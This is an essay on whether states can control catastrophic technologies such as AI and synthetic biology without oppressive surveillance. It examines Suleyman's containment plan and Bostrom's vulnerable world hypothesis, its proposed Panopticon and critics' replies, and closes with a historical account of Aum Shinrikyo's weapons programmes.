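# Surveillance or catastrophe: whether states can control dangerous technologies without oppressive monitoring

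## What the dilemma says

Some technologies allow a small group to do harm on a scale that once took an army. A state that controls them loosely may face an attack that kills millions, but controlling them tightly enough to rule this out may require watching citizens so closely that they are no longer free. In a 2023 book, Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind and now runs Microsoft AI, used the name "the dilemma" for the claim that governments must fail in one of these two ways.

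In this debate, catastrophe usually means an engineered pandemic, a crippling cyberattack or something of similar scale. The opposite failure is a government that knows so much about everybody that dissent becomes too risky. Almost nobody defends either outcome, but people disagree about whether a state can avoid both.

### The argument in five steps

The dilemma is easier to test as a chain of separate claims:

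1. Dangerous capability spreads. The knowledge, machines and software for mass harm get cheaper and easier to use, until a great many people have them.
2. A few of those people would misuse them.
3. Only close monitoring of what people do would stop those few reliably.
4. Monitoring that close tends to become oppressive, whatever the reason for starting it.
5. Therefore a state faces catastrophe if it does not monitor and oppression if it does.

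The four premises are all at least mostly empirical. Prices and skill requirements are evidence of whether capability spreads, and past attacks are evidence of how many people want to cause mass death. Whether anything short of close monitoring works is a question about police work, supply chains and defences, and the history of surveillance states is evidence of how monitoring turns out. The premises also involve value judgements, because what counts as "reliably" depends on how much risk a society will accept, and what counts as "oppressive" depends on how much intrusion it can bear. Since monitoring only tends to become oppressive, the conclusion is about what is likely, and a lucky or careful state could monitor closely without oppression.

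An example with invented numbers shows how the premises depend on each other. Suppose a million people could each carry out a catastrophic attack, and each independently has a one in ten million chance of trying each year. On average there would be 0.1 attempts a year, or one a decade, with about a 63 per cent chance of at least one attempt in ten years. If every attempt succeeds unless the police stop it, they must stop 99 in every 100 to reduce the risk to roughly 1 per cent a decade. Hardly any police force meets that standard, which is why monitoring everyone enters the argument so quickly. But the risk would also fall to roughly 1 per cent, without any police interception, if only ten thousand people were capable of an attack or if defences made 99 in 100 attacks fail. The argument therefore depends on the claim that only monitoring can reduce the risk enough.

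### Surveillance and other kinds of control

Much also depends on the kind of monitoring. Mass surveillance means collecting information on a whole population without individual suspicion, as when a government stores the call records of every telephone customer. Targeted surveillance means monitoring particular people, sites or transactions for a stated reason, such as wiretapping one suspect or inspecting a nuclear plant. Some cases are harder to classify. A company that checks every order for synthetic DNA against a list of dangerous sequences monitors all its customers without suspecting any of them. This is still targeted surveillance, because the company checks one kind of transaction for one stated purpose and learns nothing about the rest of its customers' lives.

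Surveillance is also only one form of control. A government can require a licence to buy a machine, ban exports, guard materials, or make a company pay for the harm its product does. None of these requires a file on the whole population, but they do require some watching, because a licence means little unless somebody can find the people who operate without one. How intrusive that search becomes depends on what the forbidden activity looks like from outside. A uranium enrichment plant is large and inspectors can walk through it, whereas someone doing forbidden work at a garage bench is hard to tell apart from anyone else working in a garage.

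### From von Neumann to Bostrom

The worry is more than seventy years old. The mathematician John von Neumann, then a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, set it out in a Fortune article, *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955). He argued that industrial societies had long absorbed the strains of new technology by spreading over more territory and joining into larger political units. But he thought they were running out of room to expand, because nuclear weapons had effects that reached across the whole earth, and deliberate control of the climate might soon have them too.

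Von Neumann called banning dangerous inventions and keeping the rest a pseudosolution. Useful and harmful techniques lie so close together, he wrote, that nobody can "separate the lions from the lambs". He pointed out that officials who tried to keep military science apart from open science succeeded for perhaps five years at a time, whereas a ban on a dangerous technology would have to be permanent. It would also have to be worldwide, because the military value of the harmful techniques rewards whoever breaks the ban first. An authority strong enough to enforce such a ban could exist only if nations had already settled their conflicts, and then the ban would hardly be what saved them. He also thought that prohibition went against the spirit of the industrial age, and that people would accept it only after the disasters they feared had happened.

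Von Neumann was thinking about rival states, and his essay does not discuss lone attackers or surveillance. He thought energy might be free within a few decades and expected large-scale intervention in the climate on a similar timetable. Neither happened, though he did warn that most first guesses about such changes are wrong. His point about lions and lambs does not depend on those forecasts. It matters for the dilemma because it rules out the easiest solution, which is to give up the harmful half of a technology and lose nothing. He offered no alternative scheme. "For progress there is no cure," he wrote, and the only safety he could see was in a long series of small, correct decisions.

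In 2019 the philosopher Nick Bostrom extended the dilemma to individuals. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless policing or global governance becomes far stronger. In a 2023 survey of catastrophic AI risks, Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors warned that governments afraid of misuse could overreact and entrench a totalitarian regime.

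### Suleyman's version

*The Coming Wave*, by Suleyman and the publisher Michael Bhaskar, came out the same year and is the fullest popular statement of both fears together. The "wave" is a cluster of technologies around AI and synthetic biology (the design and engineering of living organisms). Three definitions in the glossary contain most of the argument.

*Containment* is "the ability to monitor, curtail, control, and potentially even close down technologies". Monitoring is only one of these four abilities, so containment is much broader than surveillance, and a government could have much of one and little of the other. *The dilemma* is the growing likelihood that new technologies, and even their absence, lead to catastrophic or dystopian outcomes. *The narrow path* is a possible balance between openness and closure in containing these technologies that avoids both catastrophe and dystopia.

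Suleyman expects the new technologies to spread because almost every basic technology before them became cheaper, easier to use and widespread. He says four features make the new ones harder to contain: they have many uses, they improve very fast, small actors can produce outsized effects with them, and they increasingly operate without a human in charge. States and companies also have military and commercial reasons to keep developing them.

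In the opening chapter, Suleyman relies on an anecdote to establish the danger. Shortly before the COVID-19 pandemic, he attended a university seminar at which a professor showed how fast the price of DNA synthesizers was falling. These machines print strands of DNA to order, cost a few tens of thousands of dollars and fit on a bench. The professor concluded that a single person today probably "has the capacity to kill a billion people". The audience objected that such diseases must be hard to make, and that somebody could lock down the databases or secure the hardware. Suleyman treats these replies as pessimism aversion, his term for the habit of looking away from dark conclusions. They may have been, but they were also reasonable technical objections, and the chapter does not answer them. The professor's estimate is also weak evidence because Suleyman names neither the speaker nor the university.

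He argues that engineered pandemics, AI-driven cyberattacks and automated wars may each be unlikely, but could do so much damage that governments cannot ignore them. He predicts that some countries will respond with a high-tech authoritarianism meant to slow the spread of these capabilities, which will require enormous surveillance and deep intrusion into private life. In his account, this leads to a system that watches everyone all the time and that its builders defend as protection against the worst case.

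Suleyman is forecasting what frightened governments would do. He does not claim in the chapter that surveillance would work, so his version depends on fewer assumptions than the five-step argument. Governments could build a surveillance state out of fear even if it never caught an attacker, and a country could then suffer both oppression and catastrophe.

Suleyman sees a third danger in refusing the technology. He expects calls for bans, boycotts and moratoriums but doubts that they will succeed, since no state or company will readily give up so much power and money on its own. He thinks a successful ban would also be risky, because societies that stop developing technology are historically unstable and prone to collapse, as they lose the ability to solve their problems. This is why his definition includes the words "even their absence". The chapter gives no argument for this claim about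 stagnant societies, but the claim matters, because a society that could safely wait would have a way out of the dilemma. He thinks the chances of staying on the narrow path shrink as the technology gets cheaper and more powerful.

Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, later built a TED talk around the phrase. The published text (Harris 2025, in *The Narrow Path*) describes two directions for AI policy. "Let It Rip" means open-sourcing and deregulating AI so that every business, laboratory and teenager gets the newest models, which would probably lead to chaos: fraud, floods of deepfakes, attacks on infrastructure and dangerous new biology. "Lock It Down" means leaving AI to a few trusted and heavily regulated companies or states, which would probably lead to dystopia.

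Harris's dystopia differs a little from Suleyman's, because Harris worries most about who would hold the power. He treats surveillance as one way an authoritarian state would use that power, whereas Suleyman treats it as the means by which states try to keep control. The measures Harris proposes are mild compared with the danger he describes: product liability, limits on manipulative AI companions for children, protection for whistleblowers, and campaigning against pervasive surveillance. None of them involves watching the public, and it is hard to see how any would stop a determined attacker with an open model. Harris calls them first steps. He cites the nuclear test ban and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer as cases where countries stopped a race they had once thought inevitable, though he admits that AI is much harder. On the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), he was still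 asking how to avoid misuse, concentrated power and ubiquitous surveillance all at once.

### The ten steps, and who would watch whom

Suleyman and Bhaskar offer a ten-step plan that starts with code and DNA and works outwards to treaties and public opinion. Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs go through the steps in *AI's Wave*, a 2024 review in Issues in Science and Technology. Some of the steps cannot work unless one party monitors another.

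| Step | What it asks for | Monitoring, and of whom |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical safety | A research programme on the scale of Apollo | None beyond developers testing their own systems |
| 2. Audits | Outside checks that safety measures work | Yes: developers and their systems |
| 3. Choke points | Slowing development, for instance through export controls | Yes: buyers and sellers of a few critical goods |
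| 4. Makers | Critics who build, and builders who put in controls from the start | None |
| 5. Businesses | Companies that join profit to a social purpose | None beyond ordinary company reporting |
| 6. Government | States that build technology, set standards and license the riskiest work | Yes: licence holders, and anyone working without a licence |
| 7. Alliances | A counterpart to the nuclear treaties | Yes: states and the developers inside them |
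| 8. Culture | Researchers who share their failures openly | None, apart from self-reporting |
| 9. Movements | Public pressure for containment | None of the public; citizens watch companies and governments |
| 10. Coherence | Making the other steps fit together | None of its own |

Four of the ten need real monitoring, nearly all of it of companies, purchases and states. This is targeted surveillance, so in principle the plan does not need mass surveillance. But auditors will never meet someone like the person in the seminar story, who runs no company, applies for no licence and may already own the synthesizer. To reach such a person, a government would need either a choke point in the supply of materials or a much more intrusive search for unlicensed work.

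Suleyman seems aware of this. In *The Coming Wave by Mustafa Suleyman review*, published in the Guardian, Shapiro (2023) quotes his concession that stopping proliferation "means real censorship, possibly beyond national borders". Shapiro, a professor of law and philosophy at Yale, did not know exactly what this meant and did not like the sound of it. Censoring dangerous knowledge requires monitoring what people publish and send, so on this point at least the plan leans towards the oppressive surveillance it is supposed to prevent.

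### Impossible, and then required

Reviewers have mostly questioned something more basic, whether *The Coming Wave* shows that containment is possible. Its first chapter is titled "Containment Is Not Possible", and its last two are "Containment Must Be Possible" and "Ten Steps Toward Containment". Mitcham and Fuchs count three quarters of the book as support for the first title. They find many of the proposals naive. The proposed Apollo programme for AI safety, for example, uses the prestige of a hard engineering problem to promote work on one that is as much political as technical. They also wonder whether Suleyman shows the pessimism aversion he warns against. Captain Brad Worley, in Air University's review, says that Suleyman weakens his own appeal by showing how containment has failed before, as when the Ottoman Empire tried to block the printing press. Worley calls most of the ten steps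 unattainable, though he accepts them as a place to start a discussion.

Shapiro asks why a company racing to market would spend 20 per cent of its research budget on safety, and who would make states obey the treaty. He also doubts that the technologies are so hard to contain. He cites a Chinese scientist who announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls. A court sent the scientist to prison for three years, and Shapiro knew of no similar case afterwards. This is a fair example of ordinary law and disgust slowing a technology down, but the scientist announced what he had done, and a person planning an attack would keep quiet. Shapiro also hopes that AI might stall, as it has in the past, and give everyone time to adapt, but little has happened in the three years since he wrote to support that hope.

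In their review of Suleyman's *The Coming Wave* in the US military journal Joint Force Quarterly, Khooshabeh and Underwood (2025) find the inconsistency in his reliance on the nation-state. They argue that if almost anyone can soon use what China or America invents, no single state can contain it, so containment has to be international and states would have to give up some sovereignty. Suleyman does include a treaty among his steps. But the reviewers' point leads back to von Neumann's, that states able to agree on an international authority would already have solved much of the problem.

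Suleyman has a decent reply to the charge of contradiction. He writes in the first chapter that containment *appears* impossible, and that he wants nothing more than to be wrong about it. Elsewhere, in a line that Mitcham and Fuchs quote, he calls a contradictory view "the most honest assessment of where we are". His definition of containment also helps him, because it ranges from monitoring a technology to shutting it down, and a government can do some of this without the rest. One can believe that nobody will permanently halt the spread of AI and synthetic biology, but that states can slow it in some places for some years, and that the delay is worth having. On this reading, "must be possible" means that people need containment, and the ten steps are an attempt to find out how much of it they can get.

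That removes the contradiction but does less to support the plan. Suleyman also writes in the first chapter that the world urgently needs "watertight answers" on how to contain the wave, and partial containment is not watertight. If one person really can kill a billion people, a system that slows most developers and inspects most laboratories still leaves that person free to act, unless people use the extra years to develop something that makes the attack fail.

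## Bostrom's argument that safety may require watching everyone

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom asks what a state would have to do to stop, every time, a person whom licences and auditors never reach. He answers that, for some technologies that people might one day invent, every state would have to watch everybody all the time.

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning partly harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which he attributes to luck because he thinks nobody has been especially careful. People cannot put a ball back after drawing it, because they cannot un-invent things.

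### Easy nukes

Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of nuclear weapons. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. It later turned out that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both of which are very hard to make. Bostrom supposes instead that a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass had been enough to make one.

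Szilard would have wanted to keep this secret, but he could hardly have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why. Suppose he had convinced the US government to ban nuclear physics. Universities would have closed their departments, and some of the dismissed physicists would eventually have guessed the reason. Scientists abroad would have found it on their own. The government could then have tried to confiscate the ingredients, but glass and metal are everywhere. Bostrom thinks governments would have tried anyway after a few cities had been destroyed, using paid informants, constant police raids and execution on the spot for anyone caught with forbidden materials. He calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody has the means to build another bomb.

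The story makes it hard to believe that nature guarantees safety, because nobody in 1933 knew how difficult a bomb would be to build, and the difficulty did not come from policy. But the story is not evidence that a black ball exists.

### What the hypothesis claims

The vulnerable world hypothesis holds only while technology keeps developing and the world stays in what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition, which has three features. States have limited capacity for preventive policing, so they cannot reliably stop a person or small group from doing something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes. The world has limited capacity for global governance, so it cannot reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary widely. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual,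 would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them.

Bostrom counts an event as "devastation" if it does at least as much harm as killing 15 per cent of all people, or as cutting world GDP by more than half for over ten years. With 8.2 billion people alive, 15 per cent is 1.23 billion deaths. As a share of population, this is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the 1918 influenza. The Great Depression cut world GDP by perhaps 15 per cent, and most of the loss was recovered within a few years. Bostrom deliberately sets the threshold below human extinction, at a level where he thinks even people who distrust government surveillance would accept much more of it if nothing else would prevent the disaster.

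He sorts black balls into four types, and domestic surveillance matters very unequally among them.

| Type | How devastation comes about | Example | What domestic surveillance could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-1, "easy nukes" | Individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction | A bomb made of glass, metal and a battery | A great deal: police could stop attackers before they act |
| Type-2a, "safe first strike" | Powerful states gain by using a devastating weapon | A Cold War in which whoever attacks first survives | Little, and it might make conflict between states worse |
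| Type-2b, "worse global warming" | Very many people each do slight damage for ordinary gain | A climate several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide | Usually little, since regulators can penalise polluters afterwards |
| Type-0, "surprising strangelets" | People use a technology in good faith and miss a hidden danger | A physics experiment that converts the planet into strange matter | Almost nothing, since nobody is breaking a law |

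Bostrom's Type-0 vulnerability has a basis in a real miscalculation. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) opens with Castle Bravo, the 1954 American thermonuclear test whose designers expected 6 megatons and got 15. Bostrom explains that they had assumed one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would contribute nothing. Nine years earlier, before the first nuclear test, physicists at Los Alamos had correctly calculated that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. If the mistake had been in that calculation instead, no amount of policing would have prevented the disaster.

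The case for watching everyone therefore depends almost entirely on Type-1 vulnerabilities. The more destructive a technology is, the harder it can be to use and still threaten civilization. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive. But if they could use that year to make a germ that kills billions from a single release, Bostrom expects that somebody would destroy civilization within a few years.

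### Why he thinks the gentler measures fail

Bostrom considers secrecy, control of materials, deterrence and caution, and rejects each as a general solution. He argues that a secret known to many people will probably get out, even if each of them is unlikely to publish it. If 300 physicists each have a 1 per cent chance of publishing, the chance that all of them keep quiet is only about 5 per cent. Other people can also rediscover suppressed findings. When some scientists tried to hold back details of bird-flu experiments, the public argument may have drawn more attention to the results than publication would have. He admits that the known cases are biased towards failures, because successful suppression would leave no public trace.

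Bostrom thinks restricting materials works well against some threats but fails when the ingredients are already everywhere or too much of the economy depends on them. Deterrence works on people who mind getting caught, but the "apocalyptic residual" is defined as the people who would act anyway. One laboratory's caution achieves little if a careless laboratory comes along later, and a risk assessment protects nobody until it leads to some other measure.

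He also rejects a general halt to technological development. Stopping all invention worldwide is unrealistic, and he would count the resulting permanent stagnation as a catastrophe, a fear Suleyman shares. He does favour delaying especially dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. This allows more time, but it cannot solve the problem if attack permanently remains easier than defence.

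Bostrom is looking for a "general" solution, one that would work against any black ball, so he can reject a measure by imagining a single technology that gets past it. Several partial measures together might still cover every dangerous technology that people actually invent. Surveillance does not meet his standard either. He concedes that its success depends on how long an attack takes to prepare, how visible the preparations are, and whether police can tell them apart from innocent behaviour. Where all three are favourable, surveillance could deal with what he calls "a considerable chunk" of Type-1 cases, but it might fail against a weapon that anyone could make in ten minutes from kitchen supplies.

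The argument also depends partly on how Type-1 is defined. A technology belongs there only if devastation is extremely likely under present conditions, so a germ that cheap vaccines or masks would stop does not qualify. If a technology does qualify, with common ingredients and no defence, it follows almost automatically that somebody has to catch the attackers beforehand. It is not known whether such a technology will ever exist.

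### Why fewer attackers may not mean much less risk

Another option is to reduce the number of people who want to cause mass death, for example through better mental health care or less extremism. But Bostrom says that halving this group, which he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would plausibly cut Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent.

Bostrom does not write out a formula, but one follows from his assumptions. If N people are willing and able to attack, and it takes K attackers to devastate civilization, then devastation happens when N is at least K. Nobody knows in advance whether K will be one or a thousand, because nobody knows how destructive the technology will be. Bostrom therefore treats each tenfold range as equally likely, so K is as likely to lie between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100. This means K is log-uniform over a range of D powers of ten.

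Halving N changes the outcome only if K lies between N/2 and N. On a scale of powers of ten, that gap has a width of log10(2), or about 0.301, wherever N happens to be. The chance that K falls inside it is therefore

reduction in risk = log10(2) / D

The formula gives 10 per cent when D = 3 and 5 per cent when D = 6, which matches Bostrom's range. In his illustration, one attacker might be able to kill anywhere from a million people to everyone alive. This spans a little under four powers of ten, so the formula gives about 8 per cent.

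These are percentage points. If K could lie anywhere from one to a million and there are a thousand attackers, halving their number cuts the risk from 50 per cent to 45, a fall of five percentage points, or a tenth of the original risk. The result also depends on the log-uniform assumption, which reflects ignorance about K and is not based on data. Someone with good reason to think that K was close to N would expect halving the number of attackers to reduce the risk far more.

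Likewise, a police force that catches half of all attackers reduces the risk by only 5 to 10 points. Catching 99.9 per cent cuts the number who can carry out an attack by a factor of a thousand, but so does any measure that leaves only one in a thousand would-be attackers with the means to act.

Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would try to cause mass destruction and could not be deterred. One in a million of the world's 8.2 billion people is 8,200 people. Suppose that each makes one attempt and that police stop 99.99 per cent of them. On average 0.82 attempts succeed, and if the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is about 56 per cent. The world would survive the loss of one city, but if a single success releases a germ that kills billions, disaster is slightly more likely than not. To reduce the chance of a success to 1 per cent,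 police could miss only about one attacker in 800,000.

### The High-tech Panopticon

No existing police force comes near such a standard, but Bostrom describes a system that might. He calls it the High-tech Panopticon, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a guard could see into every cell. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag streams encrypted video and sound to AI software, which classifies the wearer's hand movements and nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, the software passes the feed to a monitoring station, where a "freedom officer" can speak to the wearer, ask for a better view, or send a drone or a police unit. People may take the tag off only in places with enough sensors of their own, which include most buildings and vehicles.

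Bostrom's system includes some protections. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until an investigation needs them, and people and machines watch the officers for abuse. In one variant, the system sends anonymous footage to a hundred random citizens and alerts the authorities only if at least ten find it worrying. He chose the Orwellian name to remind readers of the other ways a government could use such a system.

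Bostrom says that if monitoring one person cost about $140 a year, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP. For 8.2 billion people, the total would be about $1.15 trillion a year, which is just under 1 per cent of current world GDP at market exchange rates (slightly above $115 trillion). The $140 is a hypothetical figure, not taken from a working system, and it would have to cover officers as well as tags. In the poorest countries it would be a large share of a person's income, so rich states would have to subsidise the system there. Bostrom argues that the system might still save money, because it could nearly eliminate many ordinary crimes and the cost of policing and punishing them. All of this assumes that the system works as advertised, but even a small error rate would lead it to flag enormous numbers of innocent people.

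Bostrom suggests that a society could drift into watching everyone as people accept one convenient kind of monitoring after another, or it could start doing so in a panic. He expects that if easily made nuclear weapons had destroyed several cities, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. With 8,200 plotters, that would mean 820,000 innocent prisoners. A less drastic version would put tags only on people on a long list of suspects.

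### Building it before anyone needs it

Bostrom argues that if states wait for a black ball to appear before building such a system, they may not have time to build it. He imagines a leading laboratory publishing a paper and a blogger explaining, a week later, how anybody could use it for mass killing. There might be only hours or days of warning, whereas the surveillance system would take many years to build, not counting the years of political argument. He also doesn't trust governments to respond adequately to a known danger. During the Cold War, both sides accepted that nuclear war could destroy them, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. He acknowledges that the agreement to protect the ozone layer went much better.

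Bostrom therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving most of it switched off. A state would then have the power to prevent an attack without having to use that power every day. The danger, which he calls turnkey totalitarianism, is that a later government could simply switch the whole system on. He quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagined cameras in every home that the state turned on only with a warrant. Officials might respect that rule for years, but the cameras would be hard to remove, and a single panicked or malicious government could start using them without warrants.

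Bostrom has three answers. Engineers could design the system so that it runs only if several independent bodies agree, and so that each official sees only what a legitimate purpose requires, an approach known as structured transparency. A careful project begun in calm times might also prevent a worse one begun in a crisis. And even if the risk of totalitarianism did rise, he thinks it might be worth accepting for protection against Type-1 threats.

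The second answer is plausible, but a careful project would also give a bad government a head start. Standby mode has a practical problem too. With only a few days' warning, eight billion people must already have their tags and the software must be good at recognising an attack. It is hard to see how anyone could make it that good without running it on real people for years, so a standby system that could be trusted on its first day would have to be at least partly in use already.

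### Why one state cannot opt out

If one release of a germ could kill billions of people worldwide, surveillance in most countries would not be enough, because an attacker could work undisturbed in a country without it. Bostrom concludes that it would be unacceptable for even one state to lack continuous surveillance of its citizens or some other safeguard that works almost perfectly. An otherwise well-governed country that refused because its constitution protects privacy would be, to its neighbours, like a failed state that shelters pirates, though the danger would be far greater.

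For this reason he adds strong global governance to preventive policing. Some institution would have to make reluctant states comply. It would also have to deal with Type-2a weapons, which policing citizens cannot control because the danger comes from states themselves. With both in place, he believes, the world could withstand most black balls and keep inventing. His hypothesis does not require the institution to be democratic or even fully legitimate, and a single superpower strong enough to impose its will in an emergency would be sufficient.

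This is the harshest part of the argument, because it treats a country's decision to protect privacy as a danger to everyone else. It applies fully only to attacks that spread across borders by themselves. An attacker who can destroy one city mostly endangers the country that failed to watch him, so other states have less reason to interfere.

Bostrom nonetheless does not recommend building the Panopticon. He calls the truth of the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He offers one reason in favour of surveillance and global governance, with a strength roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He also lists reasons against them. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, people who know they are being recorded might become guarded and conventional, and a captured world government might never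 allow another political experiment. He declines to say which reasons are stronger. He would begin with partial measures, such as background checks in certain laboratories, better tracking of key biological equipment, and DNA synthesis by a few closely monitored companies instead of on privately owned machines.

Some press coverage in 2019 nevertheless presented him as an advocate of total surveillance. That is unfair, but the mistake is easy to make. He leaves out most of the arguments against surveillance because he considers them well known, so the reader sees a detailed case for it and only a short list of drawbacks. Some of those drawbacks are as uncertain and as large as the harm from a black ball. A world dictatorship that nobody could remove might do harm for centuries, so even a small chance of one is a strong reason against surveillance.

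### Is there a black ball, and would anyone see it coming?

*Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) opens with an old passage on one piece of indirect evidence, the apparent absence of other civilizations in the galaxy. We cannot tell from their absence whether they all destroyed themselves or whether humans are among the first to develop technology.

Advanced AI is a more concrete reason for concern. Nielsen argues in *ASI existential risk* that the basic danger of artificial superintelligence is the power it would confer and how much easier it would make creating dangerous technologies, whether or not the AI itself escapes control. If he is right, one invention could bring many black balls within reach. The same systems might also help people design defences faster. The outcome would then depend on whether the dangerous technology or the defence came first, and on how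 quickly everyone could get the defence.

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković objects that Bostrom's urn model considers control only after a dangerous technology has turned up, and treats invention as close to random. But Szilard, for example, took inspiration for his idea from a 1914 novel in which H. G. Wells described atomic warfare. Ćirković proposes mapping possible technologies, like the "tech trees" in strategy games, so that people can find the black balls and leave them in the urn. The map wouldn't need every detail, just as a mechanic can repair a car without knowing each of its tens of thousands of parts, because he understands how the main groups of parts fit together.

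However, Wells could not have said whether a bomb would need rare uranium or a sheet of glass, and a map would have to include that kind of detail. The mapping research that Ćirković cites includes work on choosing forecasting methods for the aerospace industry, which is a very different task from identifying a black ball. Bostrom could accept much of the proposal, since he allows that some balls give clues to their colour before anyone draws them. He would probably add that an accurate map of the easiest ways to kill a billion people would itself be very dangerous.

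### Would surveillance create more attackers?

Ćirković also argues that the size of the apocalyptic residual depends on politics. He proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant part of the residual. Growing surveillance could then start a vicious circle, in which oppression creates more people who want to destroy everything, and the extra danger justifies still more surveillance. He names the effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. She sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, comes to despise humanity, and later invites aliens to invade the earth.

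The mechanism is believable, but Ćirković argues for it mainly from a novel. He also cites scholars who found a morbid streak in totalitarian movements, but he does not estimate how many people such regimes have turned towards mass murder. With 8,200 attackers and a system that stops 99.99 per cent of them, surveillance would have to multiply the attackers ten thousandfold before it did more harm than good on this count alone. Bostrom could make this point in reply. But if one success is enough to devastate the world, even a tenfold increase in attackers would make disaster almost certain, because it would raise the expected number of successes from 0.82 to 8.2. Some of the new attackers might also work inside the monitoring stations, where they would know how to avoid detection.

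Ćirković proposes resisting totalitarian movements and deradicalising the people they have damaged, which is worth doing anyway. But if Bostrom's arithmetic is right, halving the residual this way would lower the risk by only 5 to 10 percentage points, and Ćirković himself claims only that it would help to gain time.

### How many people want mass death?

Bostrom's figure of more than one person in a million is a judgement, and he offers no survey or count to support it. He reasons that human character varies so much that for almost any terrible act, somebody would choose it out of hatred, delusion, revenge or curiosity. This makes it likely that the residual is not empty, but leaves its size unknown.

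The number may well be smaller. Many violent groups have limited goals, such as territory or a change of government, and a weapon that killed their own supporters would defeat those goals. Some will also negotiate. People who want destruction for its own sake are probably rarer and more isolated, and isolated people find it harder to recruit helpers and finish complicated projects.

Bostrom would probably answer that a true black ball would take no competence to use, so isolation would no longer protect anyone. He also thinks that a first attack would give more people the idea. He can point to Al-Qaeda and the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, both of which sought nuclear and biological weapons and in his view would probably have used them. These two organisations show that the motive exists, but they cannot support an estimate of one person in a million.

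The amount of surveillance the argument can justify depends heavily on this estimate. If the true figure is one in a billion, the world contains about eight such people instead of 8,200. Police who stopped 90 per cent of them would leave 0.82 expected successes, the same number the Panopticon leaves after stopping 99.99 per cent of the 8,200.

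## How much harm small groups have been able to do

The number of people who want mass death matters only if some of them can cause it. In Suleyman and Bhaskar's account of the seminar, the professor thought an attacker needed only motivation, because anyone with graduate training in biology, or enough enthusiasm to learn online, could already print DNA.

Attempts by motivated people are better evidence of how much harm small groups can do than the price of a synthesizer is. A cheap synthesizer removes one obstacle, but its price doesn't show how many others remain.

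### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, the sect that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995, had far more people, money and expertise than an amateur working in a garage. It grew out of a yoga studio that Shoko Asahara opened in the mid-1980s. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* reports that it had about 4,000 members by 1989 and about 10,000 in Japan by 1995, along with some two dozen properties and offices in three other countries. *The Aftermath of Aum Shinrikyo* puts its assets at over a billion dollars. The head of its biological programme had done doctoral work in virology, and another senior member was a physician. About a dozen people in the inner circle carried out the attacks, while ordinary members helped to run the weapons plants, often without knowing the plants' purpose.

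Asahara first taught that his followers could avert a coming apocalypse, then that only they would survive it, and finally that they should bring it about. Bleek traces the last change to 1990, when the cult spent millions of dollars on a parliamentary election and won hardly any votes. Some of its next projects were fantasy. Members searched the inventor Nikola Tesla's papers for an earthquake machine, and the cult bought land in Australia where it hoped to find uranium. Its chemical and biological programmes were more serious.

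Much of what outsiders know about the cult's work on biological weapons comes from *Aum Shinrikyo*, a study by Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2011) for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They interviewed former leaders of the cult, some of them on death row. Japanese investigators had concentrated on the chemical weapons, which had killed people, and apparently never questioned members in detail about the biological ones. The study therefore relies heavily on what prisoners remembered, or chose to say, more than a decade later.

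Danzig and colleagues estimate that the cult brewed about 450 tonnes of liquid that was supposed to contain botulinum toxin, a bacterial poison. The liquid had no effect on test mice or on a member who fell into the tank. In 1990 members sprayed it from trucks near two American naval bases, Narita airport, the parliament and the Imperial Palace. Nobody fell ill, and the authorities did not notice. In 1993 the cult tried again with anthrax bacteria, which killed perhaps a few birds and pets but no people. Bleek thinks the cult most likely never had a harmful strain of either organism. Even with a harmful strain, he argues, it would have struggled to grow the bacteria, avoid infecting its own members and spread the result over a wide area.

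The cult had more success with chemical weapons. On 20 March 1995, members released sarin, a nerve agent, on the Tokyo subway. Zanders, in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, counts thirteen deaths and more than 5,500 injured, while Tucker, in *Toxic Terror*, gives a dozen deaths and more than a thousand injured. The higher injury count probably includes people who went to hospital with slight symptoms or out of fear. Tucker thinks an ordinary bomb would probably have killed more people.

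Danzig and colleagues concluded that the chemical programme was more capable than the subway attack suggested, and that chemical weapons are probably more accessible to terrorists than biological ones. Presenting the study, Danzig explained that a trained chemist can follow a recipe, but growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel" (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). Researchers call this tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people learn through practice and that is hard to write down.

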